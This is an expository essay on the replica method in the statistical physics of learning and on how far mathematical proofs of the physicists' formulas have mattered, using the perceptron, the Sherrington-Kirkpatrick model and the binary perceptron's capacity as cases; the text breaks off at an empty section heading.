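# How much mathematical rigor matters for statistical-physics theories of learning

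## What a replica calculation does and which of its steps are unproved

The statistical physics of learning uses mathematics that physicists developed for large collections of interacting particles to study systems that learn from data. A network's weights correspond to the particles, and the training data correspond to random impurities in a material. The aim is to calculate how often a typical network errs on new examples after training on typical data, how many examples it needs, and when learning becomes computationally hard. Most of the methods come from the theory of spin glasses, magnetic materials in which random couplings pull the atoms in conflicting directions. In the late 1980s Elizabeth Gardner applied them to the perceptron, the simplest neural network. Cui (2024), in *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks*, credits her with the first sharp predictions of how a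 perceptron's error depends on the amount of data.

Many of these calculations are heuristic, meaning that they reach a definite formula without justifying every step. A rigorous result requires a proof of each step from the stated assumptions. Mathematicians have since proved many of the physicists' formulas, often decades later. One view is that the proofs mostly confirmed what physicists already trusted. Another is that the work of proving the formulas exposed hidden assumptions, corrected boundary cases and produced tools with wider uses. Judging between these views requires knowing where the gaps in a heuristic derivation are, and the replica method is the place to look because it is the best-known heuristic in the field.

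### A student and a teacher

The standard test case is a perceptron with d weights, which takes an input of d numbers and outputs the sign of their weighted sum, +1 or −1. A teacher perceptron with hidden weights w* labels n inputs of Gaussian noise, and a student perceptron must learn the teacher's rule from these labeled examples. Each hidden weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The number of examples per weight is α = n/d. The problem is to calculate how the test error, the probability that the student mislabels a new input, falls as α grows.

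For a small perceptron, the error depends on the random draw of the data. In the high-dimensional limit, where n and d grow together at a fixed ratio α, the random variation averages out and the error becomes a definite function of α. The overlap q between student and teacher determines this error. It is the inner product w·w* divided by d, and it equals 1 for identical weight vectors and is close to 0 for unrelated ones. By elementary geometry, two perceptrons with overlap q disagree on a fraction arccos(q)/π of random inputs, which is 50% at q = 0, 33% at q = 0.5 and 14% at q = 0.9.

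The error also depends on what the student knows in advance. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) studies the Bayes-optimal setting, where the student knows the distribution that generated the hidden weights and the rule that turns them into labels, but not the weights. The student keeps only those of the 2^d candidate vectors that reproduce all n labels and treats them as equally likely, and no other way of using the data gives a lower expected error.

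Let Z be the fraction of candidates that survive. The free energy is (1/d) log Z. (In other problems Z is a weighted sum over configurations, and some authors reverse the sign or say "free entropy".) The free energy is 0 when there are no data, and it can never drop below −log 2, because the teacher's vector always survives and is one of 2^d candidates. Physicists want the free energy because its derivatives give the errors. For example, if each survivor's weight in the sum is multiplied by exp(h w·w*), the derivative with respect to h at h = 0 is the average overlap. Montanari and Sen (2022), in *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists*, prove identities of this type for a related problem, the recovery of a hidden vector from a noisy array of numbers.

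The calculation averages log Z because Z varies so much between data sets that its mean may describe almost none of them, whereas (1/d) log Z varies little when d is large. *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist*, by Bordelon, Shan and colleagues, illustrates this with 2^X, where X is the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. The typical value of 2^X is about 2^(n/2), but its mean is (3/2)^n. At 100 tosses, the mean is about 360 times the typical value. Most of the mean comes from runs with around 67 heads, and the probability of getting 67 or more is less than one in a thousand.

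### From a logarithm to a matrix of overlaps

The target, then, is E log Z, the average of log Z over data sets. Except in special cases nobody can compute it directly. The replica method gets around the logarithm with an identity. For small r, Z^r is close to 1 + r log Z, so

E log Z = lim (E Z^r − 1)/r as r → 0.

Montanari and Sen stress that the replica identity is correct at a fixed system size, under very mild conditions. The difficulties come from how physicists use it.

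For whole-number r, the average of Z^r is manageable. Z² is the fraction of pairs of candidates that both fit the same data, Z³ is the fraction of triples that all do, and so on. The r members of such a group are the replicas. The examples are independent, so averaging over the data produces n identical factors, one per example. Each factor is the probability that the teacher and all r replicas give one random input the same label. That probability depends only on the angles between the r + 1 vectors, and so only on the matrix Q of their overlaps. *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning* (Loureiro, 2024) points out that this replaces a Gaussian average over very many dimensions with one over a few, but makes the replicas, which were independent at the start, depend on each other through Q.

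One can then sort the groups of replicas by their overlap matrix:

E Z^r ≈ ∫ dQ exp{ d [ S(Q) + α log I(Q) ] }.

Here S(Q) measures, on a logarithmic scale, the share of all groups that have overlaps Q, and I(Q) is the one-example probability. When d is large, the largest value of the bracket dominates the sum, so the saddle-point method replaces the sum over a huge number of groups with a search for the small matrix Q that maximizes the bracket. Mathematicians can make this step rigorous when r is a fixed whole number.

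The replica calculation also reverses the order of two limits. The identity requires r to go to 0 first, with d fixed, but the saddle point requires d to go to infinity first, with r fixed. Exchanging limits can change the answer. For example, rd/(1 + rd) tends to 0 if r goes to 0 first and to 1 if d goes to infinity first. Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, note that convexity arguments can justify the exchange in some models. There is no general argument for it, and Bordelon and colleagues write "Bad Math Warning" before describing the habit of taking limits in whatever order makes the arithmetic easiest.

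The next step is to find the best matrix Q. Nobody can do this in general, so physicists guess the form of the answer. Relabelling the replicas leaves the bracket unchanged, which suggests a Q with the same symmetry, in which every pair of distinct replicas has the same overlap q. This guess is called the replica-symmetric ansatz. But a symmetric function need not have a symmetric maximum. For example, the function (x − y)² on the unit square is unchanged when x and y are swapped, but its maxima are at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1).

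Replica symmetry is in effect the assumption that any two typical solutions have the same overlap, which mathematicians can try to prove. Loureiro lists Bayes-optimal inference and training with a convex loss as two classes of problems where it provably holds. The proof for Bayes-optimal inference uses what physicists call the Nishimori identity. Given the data, the teacher is statistically one more random draw from the solutions, so the overlap between two random solutions has the same distribution as the overlap between a random solution and the teacher.

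Once a single q has replaced the matrix, r appears in the formula as an ordinary number, so it can be taken to 0. Maillard and colleagues call this continuation arguably the most heuristic step. A function's values at whole-number r do not determine it elsewhere. For example, adding sin(πr), which is zero at every whole number, changes the slope at r = 0 by π, and that is the slope the method uses. Montanari and Sen raise a stronger objection. The calculation gives only the exponential growth rates of the moments, and those rates at whole-number r do not determine the limit of E log Z even in principle. They conclude that the real content of the method is the particular formula that physicists construct for the growth rates, which "surprisingly captures the probabilistic structure of the problem".

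The continuation also has the odd effect of turning the maximum over q into a minimum. This happens because r replicas contain r(r − 1)/2 pairs, which is negative once r drops below 1. Maillard and colleagues plot the change for a perceptron, where the solution is at the top of the curve when r is slightly above 1 and at the bottom when r is slightly below 1.

For the student and teacher, all this ends in a formula with two unknowns. The free energy is the value of

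ψ(s) + αΨ(q) − sq/2

after minimizing over s and maximizing over q. The function ψ is the free energy of a tiny problem, guessing one weight through Gaussian noise at signal strength s. Ψ is its counterpart for guessing one label when the student's overlap with the teacher is q. As α grows the error falls smoothly until α ≈ 1.249. There the free energy reaches its floor of −log 2, q jumps to 1, and the student makes no more errors on new inputs. The value is at least possible, since d unknown signs need at least d one-bit labels and so rule out a jump before α = 1. (The best efficient algorithm known for this problem, approximate message passing, gets there only at α ≈ 1.493.)

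Physicists used replicas to find this jump decades before Barbier and colleagues proved the formula for a broad class of output rules and weight distributions. Their proof continuously deforms the perceptron into the tiny problems and controls the change along the way. It does not justify any of the replica steps above. Maillard and colleagues still describe a rigorous treatment of the replica method itself as out of reach.

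### Clusters of solutions, and the cavity method

Outside the Bayes-optimal and convex cases, typical solutions can fall into clusters. Two solutions from the same cluster have a larger overlap q₁, and two from different clusters have a smaller overlap q₀. Physicists call this replica symmetry breaking. Giorgio Parisi built it into the calculation by dividing the replicas into blocks of size m, then giving pairs inside a block the overlap q₁ and all other pairs q₀. As r goes to 0, m changes from a whole number between 1 and r to a real number between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that two random solutions lie in different clusters. Clusters may contain smaller clusters, to any depth. In the limit of infinite depth, the Parisi formula gives the free energy by optimizing over all possible distributions of the overlap. To test whether symmetry must break, physicists examine the curvature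 at the symmetric solution. If the symmetric solution is unstable, the symmetric guess is wrong. Stability doesn't prove the guess right, because the test covers only the immediate neighbourhood of the symmetric solution.

The cavity method avoids powers of Z by adding one variable to a large system and calculating how the others influence it. In a perceptron, that influence is a sum of many small terms. If the terms are nearly independent, the sum is Gaussian, with a mean and variance that depend on the overlap. Requiring the new variable to behave like the old ones gives an equation for q. *Mean field theory of spin glasses* (2010) presents the method as equivalent to replicas in principle but easier to interpret, and as more open to rigorous study because it uses ordinary probabilities. It is also more convenient for sparse problems, where each variable interacts strongly with only a few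 others. For these problems, according to *The cavity method* (2022), it describes the clusters more transparently and leads to algorithms that work on a single instance. But near-independence is an assumption, and *Spin Glasses* (2025) notes that it fails on finite-dimensional lattices, where interactions form short loops and the cavity equations are only approximate.

### The random energy model

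In 1980 Bernard Derrida introduced and solved a model simple enough to show on paper how these steps go wrong and how Parisi's repair works. *The Random Energy Model* (Malatesta, 2025) describes it as a set of 2^N independent Gaussian energies. Here they have mean 0 and variance N/2. Z is the sum of exp(−βE) over all the energies, where the inverse temperature β controls how strongly the sum favours low ones. The free energy is (1/N) log Z.

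The naive approach averages Z before taking the logarithm. Each term has mean exp(β²N/4), so the answer is log 2 + β²/4. Any free energy also gives an entropy, which here is the logarithm of the number of configurations that contribute to the sum, divided by N. For this answer the entropy is log 2 − β²/4. At β = 2 that is 0.693 − 1 = −0.307, which would mean that e^(−0.307N) configurations contribute. This is far fewer than one, so something in the calculation is wrong.

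The naive calculation fails because rare samples dominate the average of Z. The expected number of energies near −εN is exp{N(log 2 − ε²)}, which falls below one when ε exceeds √(log 2) ≈ 0.833, so a typical sample has no energy much below −0.833N. The mean of Z at β = 2 nevertheless comes from energies near −N. Only about one sample in e^(0.307N) contains such an energy, roughly one in 2 × 10¹³ when N = 100, but the term it contributes, e^(2N), is large enough to dominate the average. The lecture notes *The quenched free energy and replicas* state the general rule that averaging log Z describes typical samples, while averaging Z describes atypical ones. In a typical sample with β above 2√(log 2) ≈ 1.665, the few lowest energies dominate the sum and the free energy is β√(log 2). At β = 2 this equals 1.665. The naive value, 1.693, is less than 2% higher but implies an impossible entropy.

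The model also shows what happens to the continuation in r. At β = 2, for every whole number r, the growth rate of E Z^r is exactly log 2 + r², because the largest contribution comes from all r replicas sitting on one exceptionally low energy. A short calculation gives the true rate at fractional r as well:

| r | True growth rate of E Z^r | log 2 + r² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.693 | 9.693 |
| 2 | 4.693 | 4.693 |
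| 1 | 1.693 | 1.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.943 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

The curve log 2 + r² gives the correct rate at every positive whole number r but is wrong near 0, the only place that matters. Below r ≈ 0.833, the true rate is a straight line whose slope, 1.665, is the correct free energy. The break occurs at r = β_c/β, where β_c = 1.665 is the transition point. *Exact Analytic Continuation with Respect to the Replica Number* derives the same expression for a version of the model with discrete energies. Ogure and Kabashima (2008), in *On analyticity with respect to the replica number in random energy models*, regard this break as the origin of one-step replica symmetry breaking. The second part of that paper distinguishes the break from the problem of non-uniqueness. In the discrete model, the continuation is unique at finite size, but the break still appears when the system becomes infinitely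 large.

Parisi's block construction gives the exact result. It puts the replicas in groups of m and assigns each group its own energy. There are r/m groups, each with growth rate log 2 + m²β²/4, so the free energy per replica is (log 2)/m + mβ²/4. This is minimized over m rather than maximized, because r is now below 1. The minimum is at m = β_c/β, exactly where the true curve breaks, and its value is β√(log 2). At β = 2, the calculation divides a total of zero replicas into groups of 0.833.

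### Grades of support

Few problems allow such a check, and the evidence behind a published number can be anything from an educated guess to a proof. Consider a single random layer of a neural network that maps n inputs to m outputs and sets negative outputs to zero (the ReLU operation). The outputs determine the inputs once m/n is large enough, but two heuristic derivations disagree about the threshold. A geometric argument, which replaced a probability that is hard to compute with the average of a topological quantity called the Euler characteristic, gave 8.34. The replica calculation of Maillard and colleagues, with clusters nested to unlimited depth, gave 6.698. Maillard and colleagues also prove that the outputs determine the inputs, with probability approaching 1, whenever m/n exceeds about 7.65, which rules out 8.34 and is consistent with 6.698 but does not prove it.

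A heuristic is better supported when it has been checked by simulation. Bordelon and colleagues derive a replica formula for the test error of ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, and compare it with experiments in 800 dimensions. In a second example, recovering a hidden vector from a noisy matrix, the simulated averages move towards the predicted curve as the matrices grow. Such checks catch large errors but are less reliable for small ones, because simulations run at finite size. In the ReLU problem, a single level of clusters gives a threshold of 6.716 instead of 6.698, and an experiment would have to resolve a difference of 0.3% to tell which is correct.

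A conditional theorem proves a result on the assumption that some explicit statement is true. Maillard and colleagues use nearly this form when they predict that the threshold lies between 6.6979 and 6.6982 if a certain bound is tight and the Parisi formula holds for this model. The reader can see what remains to be proved. Even if both assumptions are true, the digits are still unproved, because they come from a numerical iteration that nobody has shown to converge to the right solution.

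A computer-assisted theorem closes that sort of gap because its computations come with guaranteed bounds on every numerical error. Barbier and colleagues proved their formula for the perceptron but evaluated it with careful ordinary numerics, without such bounds, so the proof covers the formula behind 1.249 but not the digits. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the data have independent entries and that the student knows the true distribution of the weights, so it does not cover a student who has that distribution wrong.

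## The case that proofs mostly confirm what physicists already trusted

Michel Talagrand completed the proof of the Parisi formula, the best-known result of the replica method, in 2006, after about eight years of work. He told Dundas and Skau in *Abel interview 2024* that he "wouldn't say this is an important result". He thought it removed a "thorn" in the flesh of mathematicians, who had been unable to reproduce the physicists' work. Talagrand recalled that soon after the proof, Giorgio Parisi told an audience in Paris that they could now be sure of the solution. Talagrand took this as a kindness, because "every physicist was absolutely convinced that Parisi had found the right solution". The proof also needed no new mathematics, although physicists had expected that it would.

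Some learning researchers share this judgement. Aubin (2020) writes in *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* that proving a heuristic result "does not provide new essential understanding of the system behavior", although this doctoral thesis itself contains several proofs of replica formulas. In his view, a proof helps by bringing the same formula to a wider audience. Physicists had worked out many learning curves by the mid-1990s, but computer scientists largely ignored these results, mainly because the methods lacked rigor, and the physicists moved on to other things.

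Geometers had a similar argument in the 1990s about formulas from quantum field theory, after Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn called for a clear separation between proved and speculative mathematics. The geometer Michael Atiyah replied in 1994 that mathematics would have been poorer if Leonhard Euler, who summed divergent series, or Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often worked by insight, had been held to that standard. He wanted mathematicians to accept the physicists' formulas with "gratitude tempered with caution". He pointed out that rigorous proofs by other methods had already followed in many important cases, which gave additional confidence in the heuristic arguments behind the formulas. Each proof therefore supports both its own formula and the method behind the formulas that nobody has proved yet.

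In *Response to Jaffe and Quinn*, the physicist Daniel Friedan (1994) paraphrased Enrico Fermi as saying that an experiment that finds something unexpected is a discovery, while one "which finds the expected" is a measurement. Friedan was writing about experiments, but the distinction applies equally well to proofs, and Talagrand's theorem was a measurement by that standard because it confirmed what physicists already expected.

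### The Parisi formula, 1975 to 2006

The history of the formula is the best evidence for this view, because the first answer was wrong and physicists corrected it themselves.

In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick published a simplified model of a spin glass. Each of N atoms has a spin σ equal to +1 or −1, and each pair has a random Gaussian coupling g, which favours equal spins if positive and opposite spins if negative. The energy is −(1/√N) Σ gᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, summed over all pairs. Finding the ground state, the arrangement with the lowest energy, is like dividing N people with random likes and dislikes into two groups so that friends are together and enemies apart. The ground-state value below is the energy per spin of this arrangement, with the minus sign dropped.

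Charbonneau (2022), in *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique*, reconstructs how the model came about. Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson had just applied replicas to a more realistic spin glass, and Sherrington wanted an exactly solvable problem on which to test the approximations Edwards had made. He and Kirkpatrick assumed replica symmetry. Chatterjee (2026), in *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*, gives their free energy in modern form. Without an external magnetic field it is

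log 2 + E log cosh(β√q x) + β²(1 − q)²/4,

where x is a standard Gaussian variable, β is the inverse temperature and the overlap q solves q = E tanh²(β√q x).

At high temperature, when β is below 1, the only solution is q = 0 and the formula reduces to log 2 + β²/4. Michael Aizenman, Joel Lebowitz and David Ruelle later proved this part correct. At low temperature the formula fails. As β grows, it approaches 0.798β − 0.159, where 0.798 is √(2/π), the predicted ground-state value, and −0.159 is −1/(2π), the predicted entropy per spin. These two predictions cannot both be right, because Z is a sum of positive terms. If the ground-state value were 0.798, the ground state alone would contribute exp(0.798βN) to Z, so (1/N) log Z would be at least 0.798β, which is more than the formula gives.

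Sherrington and Kirkpatrick noticed the negative entropy before they submitted the paper in October 1975, partly by luck. Edwards and Anderson had modelled spins as arrows that can point in any direction, and in classical physics the entropy of such continuous variables can correctly be negative. Sherrington chose two-valued spins because the algebra looked easier, and the entropy of two-valued spins cannot be negative.

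David Thouless refereed the paper, and Sherrington remembers him insisting that the model could not be "exactly solvable", because the solution was wrong. Thouless at first suspected a slip in the algebra, but he had the calculation checked and there was none. He told Anderson that he suspected the assumption that all pairs of replicas have the same overlap. A few weeks later, in a letter to Edwards that December, he wrote that the continuation to zero replicas, which he called the "n = 0 business", was not what worried him most. The calculation had several unproved steps, and Thouless identified the faulty one without a proof, within about six weeks of the paper's submission.

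In 1977 he asked his student Jairo de Almeida to test the suspicion by calculating what happens when the overlaps move slightly away from their common value. The symmetric solution is stable only if

β² E sech⁴(β√q x) ≤ 1.

With q = 0, this condition requires β ≤ 1, and the proved high-temperature result also ends at β = 1. At β = 10, the left side of the condition is about 5.5. Without a magnetic field, the symmetric solution is unstable at every temperature below the transition.

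This calculation showed where the error was but did not supply a replacement. Michael Moore, a colleague, remembers Thouless saying that there must be infinitely many ways to break the symmetry and asking what the chances were of finding the right one. Aubin lists several attempts, starting with André Blandin's 1978 proposal to divide the replicas into blocks. In 1979 Parisi found the scheme that worked, which divides the blocks into smaller blocks, and those into smaller ones, without end.

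A stripped-down version of Parisi's scheme already shows how the correction works. Suppose that two low-energy arrangements are either almost identical or completely unrelated. In the limit of zero temperature, the discrete form of the Parisi formula that Chatterjee gives then reduces to the minimum over μ of

μ/4 + log(2Φ(μ))/μ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. As μ goes to 0 this tends to 0.798, the symmetric answer. The minimum is near μ = 0.8, where the value is 0.769. Allowing clusters within clusters, to unlimited depth, lowers it to 0.7632. The symmetric value was therefore 4.5% too high, and a single level of clusters removes about five-sixths of the error.

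Francesco Guerra proved in 2003 that the true free energy cannot exceed Parisi's value, and Talagrand proved the matching lower bound in 2006, which confirmed Parisi's formula. Physicists had found the mistake in the first formula in the year it appeared and had replaced it by 1979, more than two decades before these proofs. Some of the physicists' other results remain unproved. De Almeida and Thouless calculated the boundary of the region where the symmetric solution is correct in 1978, but Chatterjee describes proving exactly where that solution holds, when an external field is present, as a persistent analytic challenge.

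### How to check a formula without proving it

The easiest check is the sign of the entropy. When the variables are discrete, a negative entropy rules a formula out, but a positive entropy is little evidence that the formula is correct. For example, the symmetric formula for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is already wrong just below the transition temperature, where its entropy is about 0.44 per spin. The stability calculation detects the error at those temperatures, but it too can only rule a solution out.

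Physicists also derive the same quantity in a second way, a habit as old as the replica method. Mark Kac used replicas in 1968 to study vibrations in a chain of random masses, and his postdoctoral researcher Ta-Feng Lin then confirmed that the answer matched Freeman Dyson's earlier solution. Anderson recalled that he and Edwards had included a calculation without replicas in their 1975 paper, and that it was a welcome check on mathematics they found very unfamiliar. For the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, Thouless, Anderson and Richard Palmer wrote equations for the average direction of each spin without using replicas. Their equations agree with the symmetric solution at high temperature. At low temperature, physicists expect the equations to have many solutions, which fits Parisi's picture of many clusters.

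Such agreement is stronger evidence when the two methods differ more. A replica calculation and a cavity calculation that both assume a single cluster will agree even if there are many clusters, so their agreement mainly rules out algebra mistakes. Exactly solvable models provide a more independent test. Derrida extended his random energy model by correlating the energies through a tree, which builds in clusters within clusters. Mathematicians can calculate this model's free energy and overlaps directly. This shows that Parisi's hierarchy is a consistent possibility, but not that the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model has such a hierarchy.

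Simulation does not depend on any of the assumptions in the derivation. In his reply to Jaffe and Quinn, James Glimm observed that data usually constrain speculation in physics, and that mathematicians who want to speculate more will need data too, including computer experiments. Learning theory can readily supply such data, because anyone can generate artificial data and train a model on them. An error of 4.5%, like the one in the symmetric ground-state value, is large enough to show up in such experiments.

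### The record in learning

Many of the physicists' formulas for learning have since become theorems. Reeves and Pfister (2019) write in *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE* that researchers commonly conjecture a result with the replica method and later prove it with very different techniques.

Their own example is the recovery of N unknown numbers from M noisy measurements, each of which is a random linear combination of the unknowns. In 2005 Dongning Guo and Sergio Verdú used replicas to derive a formula for the best achievable error. It replaces the whole problem with the estimation of one unknown number through Gaussian noise at some signal strength s. If the noise in each measurement has variance 1 and δ = M/N, minimizing their formula leads to

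s = δ/(1 + error(s)),

where error(s) is the mean squared error of the one-number problem. The errors in the other unknowns act as extra noise, and this reduces the signal strength. For example, if the unknowns are Gaussian with variance 1, then error(s) = 1/(1 + s), and with two measurements per unknown the solution is s = √2, an error of 0.414. Random matrix theory gives the same number for this case without replicas. It offers no such shortcut for other distributions, such as unknowns that are mostly zero. There the equation can have several solutions, and the formula selects the one with the lowest value of the function it minimizes. Reeves and Pfister proved in 2016 that the formula is exact when the measurement coefficients are independent Gaussians, and other researchers published a proof in the same year.

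The student-teacher perceptron is a generalized linear model, one in which the output depends on a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed rule, possibly with noise. Géza Györgyi and others used replicas to calculate the perceptron's learning curve in 1990, including the sudden jump to zero error when the weights are +1 or −1. Barbier and colleagues proved the formula for the optimal error in 2017 without having to change it.

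A committee machine is a small two-layer network whose output is the majority vote of several perceptrons. In 1992 and 1993 physicists predicted that with few data all the student's perceptrons learn the same weights, and that beyond a critical amount of data each one specializes and matches a different perceptron of the teacher. Aubin and five co-authors confirmed the underlying formula in 2018, but their proof relies on a technical assumption that they did not prove.

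The remaining group is convex problems, in which training minimizes a bowl-shaped function. Examples are ridge regression, logistic regression and support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin. A bowl-shaped function has no separate valleys where clusters of solutions could form, which explains why replica symmetry holds even when the learner has the wrong model of the data. Physicists published replica results for linear regression in 1991 and for support vector machines in 1999. In 2020 Aubin and three co-authors used an inequality for Gaussian processes, rather than replicas, to prove the replica formula for the test error of linear classifiers with a convex loss and a penalty on the squared weights.

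| Formula | Derived | Proved | Changed by the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, symmetric | 1975 | Only at high temperature; physicists replaced the rest in 1979 | – |
| Free energy of the same model, Parisi | 1979 | 2003–2006 | No |
| Optimal error of the perceptron | 1990 | 2017 | No |
| Optimal error of the committee machine | 1992–1993 | 2018, given one unproved assumption | No |
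| Test error with convex loss | 1990s | 2020 for a general class | No |
| Recovery from noisy linear measurements | 2005 | 2016 | No |

Takahashi (2022) argues in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers on High-Dimensional Gaussian Mixture* that the replica method, when applied properly, often reaches a correct answer with less effort than a proof. He notes that most of its predictions agree with experiments and that some have since been proved. He therefore uses it to study a procedure in which a classifier repeatedly retrains on its own guesses, a much more complicated problem than those in the table.

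### What the record leaves out

A list of proved formulas cannot be used to estimate how often the physicists' method fails, because false formulas cannot be proved. If physicists published a hundred formulas and twenty were wrong, mathematicians could prove at most the other eighty, and every theorem would still agree with its prediction. Estimating the failure rate would require knowing how many formulas mathematicians tried to prove and gave up on because they were wrong, or never tried because they looked doubtful, and nobody keeps a record of these.

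The proof methods make this worse. Aubin notes that most of the proofs in his thesis need the replica answer as their starting point. A mathematician who starts from a wrong answer will get stuck, and may not be able to tell whether the formula or the technique is at fault. A long wait for a proof does not show that the formula is wrong, either. Physicists predicted the capacity of the binary perceptron in 1989, and the proof came only in 2026. The symmetric formula of 1975 is in the table because its failure became famous, while the failed attempts to break the symmetry before Parisi are now rarely mentioned.

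Friedan observed in his letter that rigorous work earns substantial credit when it shows a theoretical idea to be wrong. If so, mathematicians have a good reason to look for false formulas and publish what they find, as Maillard and colleagues did when their bound ruled out the threshold of 8.34 for the ReLU layer. The fact that few standard replica results have been refuted is then some evidence for them, but only weak evidence, because refuting a formula rigorously can be as hard as proving one.

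Talagrand's remark also describes physicists in the early 2000s, who had had more than twenty years to test Parisi's solution. Chatterjee writes that, for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, the solution rested mainly on physical arguments for a long time, and Charbonneau describes replica symmetry breaking as "still not uncontroversial" in its fifth decade. Someone deciding in 1980 whether to rely on the formula would have had much less evidence than the physicists Talagrand remembers.

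A defender of the physicists can reply that they trusted results more when the checks were better. When Sherrington and Kirkpatrick submitted their low-temperature result, they knew it had a serious problem. Talagrand told Dundas and Skau that nobody knows how to handle the Edwards-Anderson model, in which atoms interact only with their neighbours, and that physicists do not agree on its solution. Good checks are missing for this model, and the same community, using the same methods, has withheld its trust for fifty years. This is a better argument than the track record because it does not depend on which formulas mathematicians chose to prove.

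The case that proofs mostly confirm what physicists already trusted depends on physicists having other ways to check their predictions. In learning, the most direct check, simulation, is sometimes unavailable because a simulation can only run an algorithm that finishes in reasonable time. For the perceptron with weights of +1 or −1, no known efficient algorithm matches the best possible student between 1.249 and 1.493 examples per weight. In that range, an experimenter can test the prediction of zero error only by searching through all 2^d settings of the d weights, which is feasible for a few dozen weights but not for a thousand. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to believe the formula there, and they were right, but the proof confirmed it for large networks, which no simulation could have done.

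## The capacity of the binary perceptron, predicted in 1989 and proved in 2026

Mathematicians took 37 years to prove the physicists' value for the storage capacity of the binary perceptron, ten years longer than they took to prove the Parisi formula. Because the prediction is a single number, it is easy to tell what the proofs changed and what they didn't.

A binary perceptron has N weights, each +1 or −1. It stores M random patterns with random labels if it labels every pattern correctly. Because no teacher generates the labels, there may be no weight vector w that does this. Reversing the sign of each pattern labeled −1 turns the task into M inequalities, g·w > 0, one for each pattern g. The capacity is the largest ratio α = M/N at which some w satisfies all of them.

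Physicists wanted to know this number because it limits how much a network can remember. *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings* (Krauth and Mézard, 1989) studies a network in which the weights leading into each neuron form a separate perceptron of this kind. If the weights can be any real numbers, the capacity is 2, a value that Thomas Cover found in 1965 and Elizabeth Gardner recovered with the replica method in 1987. Weights of ±1 are the opposite extreme, with one bit of precision each.

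### An upper bound of 1 and a prediction of 1.27

The capacity is at most 1, by a simple counting argument. For any fixed w, a random pattern satisfies g·w > 0 with probability 1/2, so all M patterns do with probability 2^(−M). There are 2^N weight vectors, so the expected number of solutions is 2^(N−M), and the probability that at least one solution exists cannot exceed this number. With 100 weights and 110 patterns, that probability is at most 2^(−10), about one in a thousand, and for any α above 1 it goes to zero as N grows. The same bound follows from information theory, since N one-bit weights cannot store more than N random bits.

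In 1988 Gardner and Bernard Derrida published a replica-symmetric calculation that gave a capacity of 4/π ≈ 1.27. They tracked the overlap q between two typical solutions as α grows and looked for the point where q reaches 1, where they reasoned that the set of solutions has shrunk to a single vector. At that capacity, a perceptron with 100 weights could store 127 patterns, but the chance that any solution exists for that many patterns is below one in 100 million. Gardner and Derrida knew that something was wrong and showed that replica symmetry must break.

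Krauth and Mézard calculated that the symmetric solution becomes unstable only at α ≈ 1.015. It therefore passes the standard stability test for α between 1 and 1.015, even though the count above rules it out there.

### Where the entropy reaches zero

In the replica-symmetric calculation the entropy, here the logarithm of the number of solutions divided by N, equals

E log(2 cosh(√ψ x)) − ψ(1 − q)/2 + α E log Φ(√(q/(1 − q)) x),

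where x is a standard Gaussian variable and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The second unknown, ψ, is the variance of the total push that the patterns exert on one weight. Two equations determine q and ψ for each α. With no patterns the entropy is log 2, because all 2^N vectors are solutions. It falls as α grows and reaches zero near α = 0.833, where q is only about 0.56. Beyond that point it is negative, so the formula cannot be right there.

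Krauth and Mézard had two candidates for the capacity, 0.833 and 1.27, and needed a calculation without negative entropy to choose between them. They allowed one level of Parisi's clusters and found a solution only when the overlap inside a cluster equals 1, so that each cluster is a single weight vector. They also introduced a temperature, which allows a weight vector to mislabel some patterns with a penalty. As the temperature falls, the entropy reaches zero at a critical temperature and the number of errors then stops falling, as in Derrida's random energy model. The critical temperature drops to zero at α = 0.833, which is the capacity. Above this α, the critical temperature is positive and the number of errors stops falling before it reaches zero, so no weight vector stores every pattern. On this account, the symmetric formula is correct up to 0.833, and the mistake of 1988 was to take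 the capacity from the wrong point on it.

As a cross-check, they let the weights lie anywhere on a sphere. The solutions then fill a region of the sphere, and Gardner's formula gives that region's share of the surface. The 2^N vectors with entries ±1 also lie on this sphere. If these points fall in the region no more often than random points would, the last of them leaves the region when its share shrinks to 2^(−N), at about 0.85.

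| Patterns per weight | What happens there |
|---|---|
| 0.833 | The entropy of the symmetric solution reaches zero |
| 0.847 | The solutions on the sphere fill a share 2^(−N) of it |
| 1 | The expected number of ±1 solutions drops below one |
| 1.015 | The symmetric solution becomes unstable |
| 1.273 | The overlap in the symmetric solution reaches 1 |

Krauth and Mézard wrote that their solution "might be exact". Adding a second level of clusters did not change the solution in the cases they tried, but this check relied on difficult numerical work, and they could not treat unlimited levels. A few months earlier, in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, Mézard (1989) had rederived Gardner's equations with the cavity method. He showed that replica symmetry in this problem amounts to assuming that the weights are only weakly correlated with each other and that the constraints from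 different patterns are too. He did not settle whether either assumption holds for weights of ±1.

Simulations agreed with 0.833 but could not establish it. An early one, on small systems, gave 0.75 ± 0.05. Milde and Kobe (1997), in *An exact learning algorithm for autoassociative neural networks with binary couplings*, used a search that finds every solution, on systems of up to 40 neurons. Extrapolating to infinite size with a quadratic curve, they obtained 0.834 for Gaussian patterns, 0.832 for uniformly distributed ones and 0.827 for ±1 patterns with an even number of neurons. The quadratic fit failed for ±1 patterns with an odd number. They had no theory of how the capacity should depend on size, so the choice of curve was a guess. Some physicists also doubted that the capacity had a single value. *The binary perceptron and general aspects of non-self-averaged quantities*, a 1993 article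 in *Physica A*, raised the possibility that the capacity keeps a finite spread even in infinitely large systems, and supported it with simulations.

### Bounds from above

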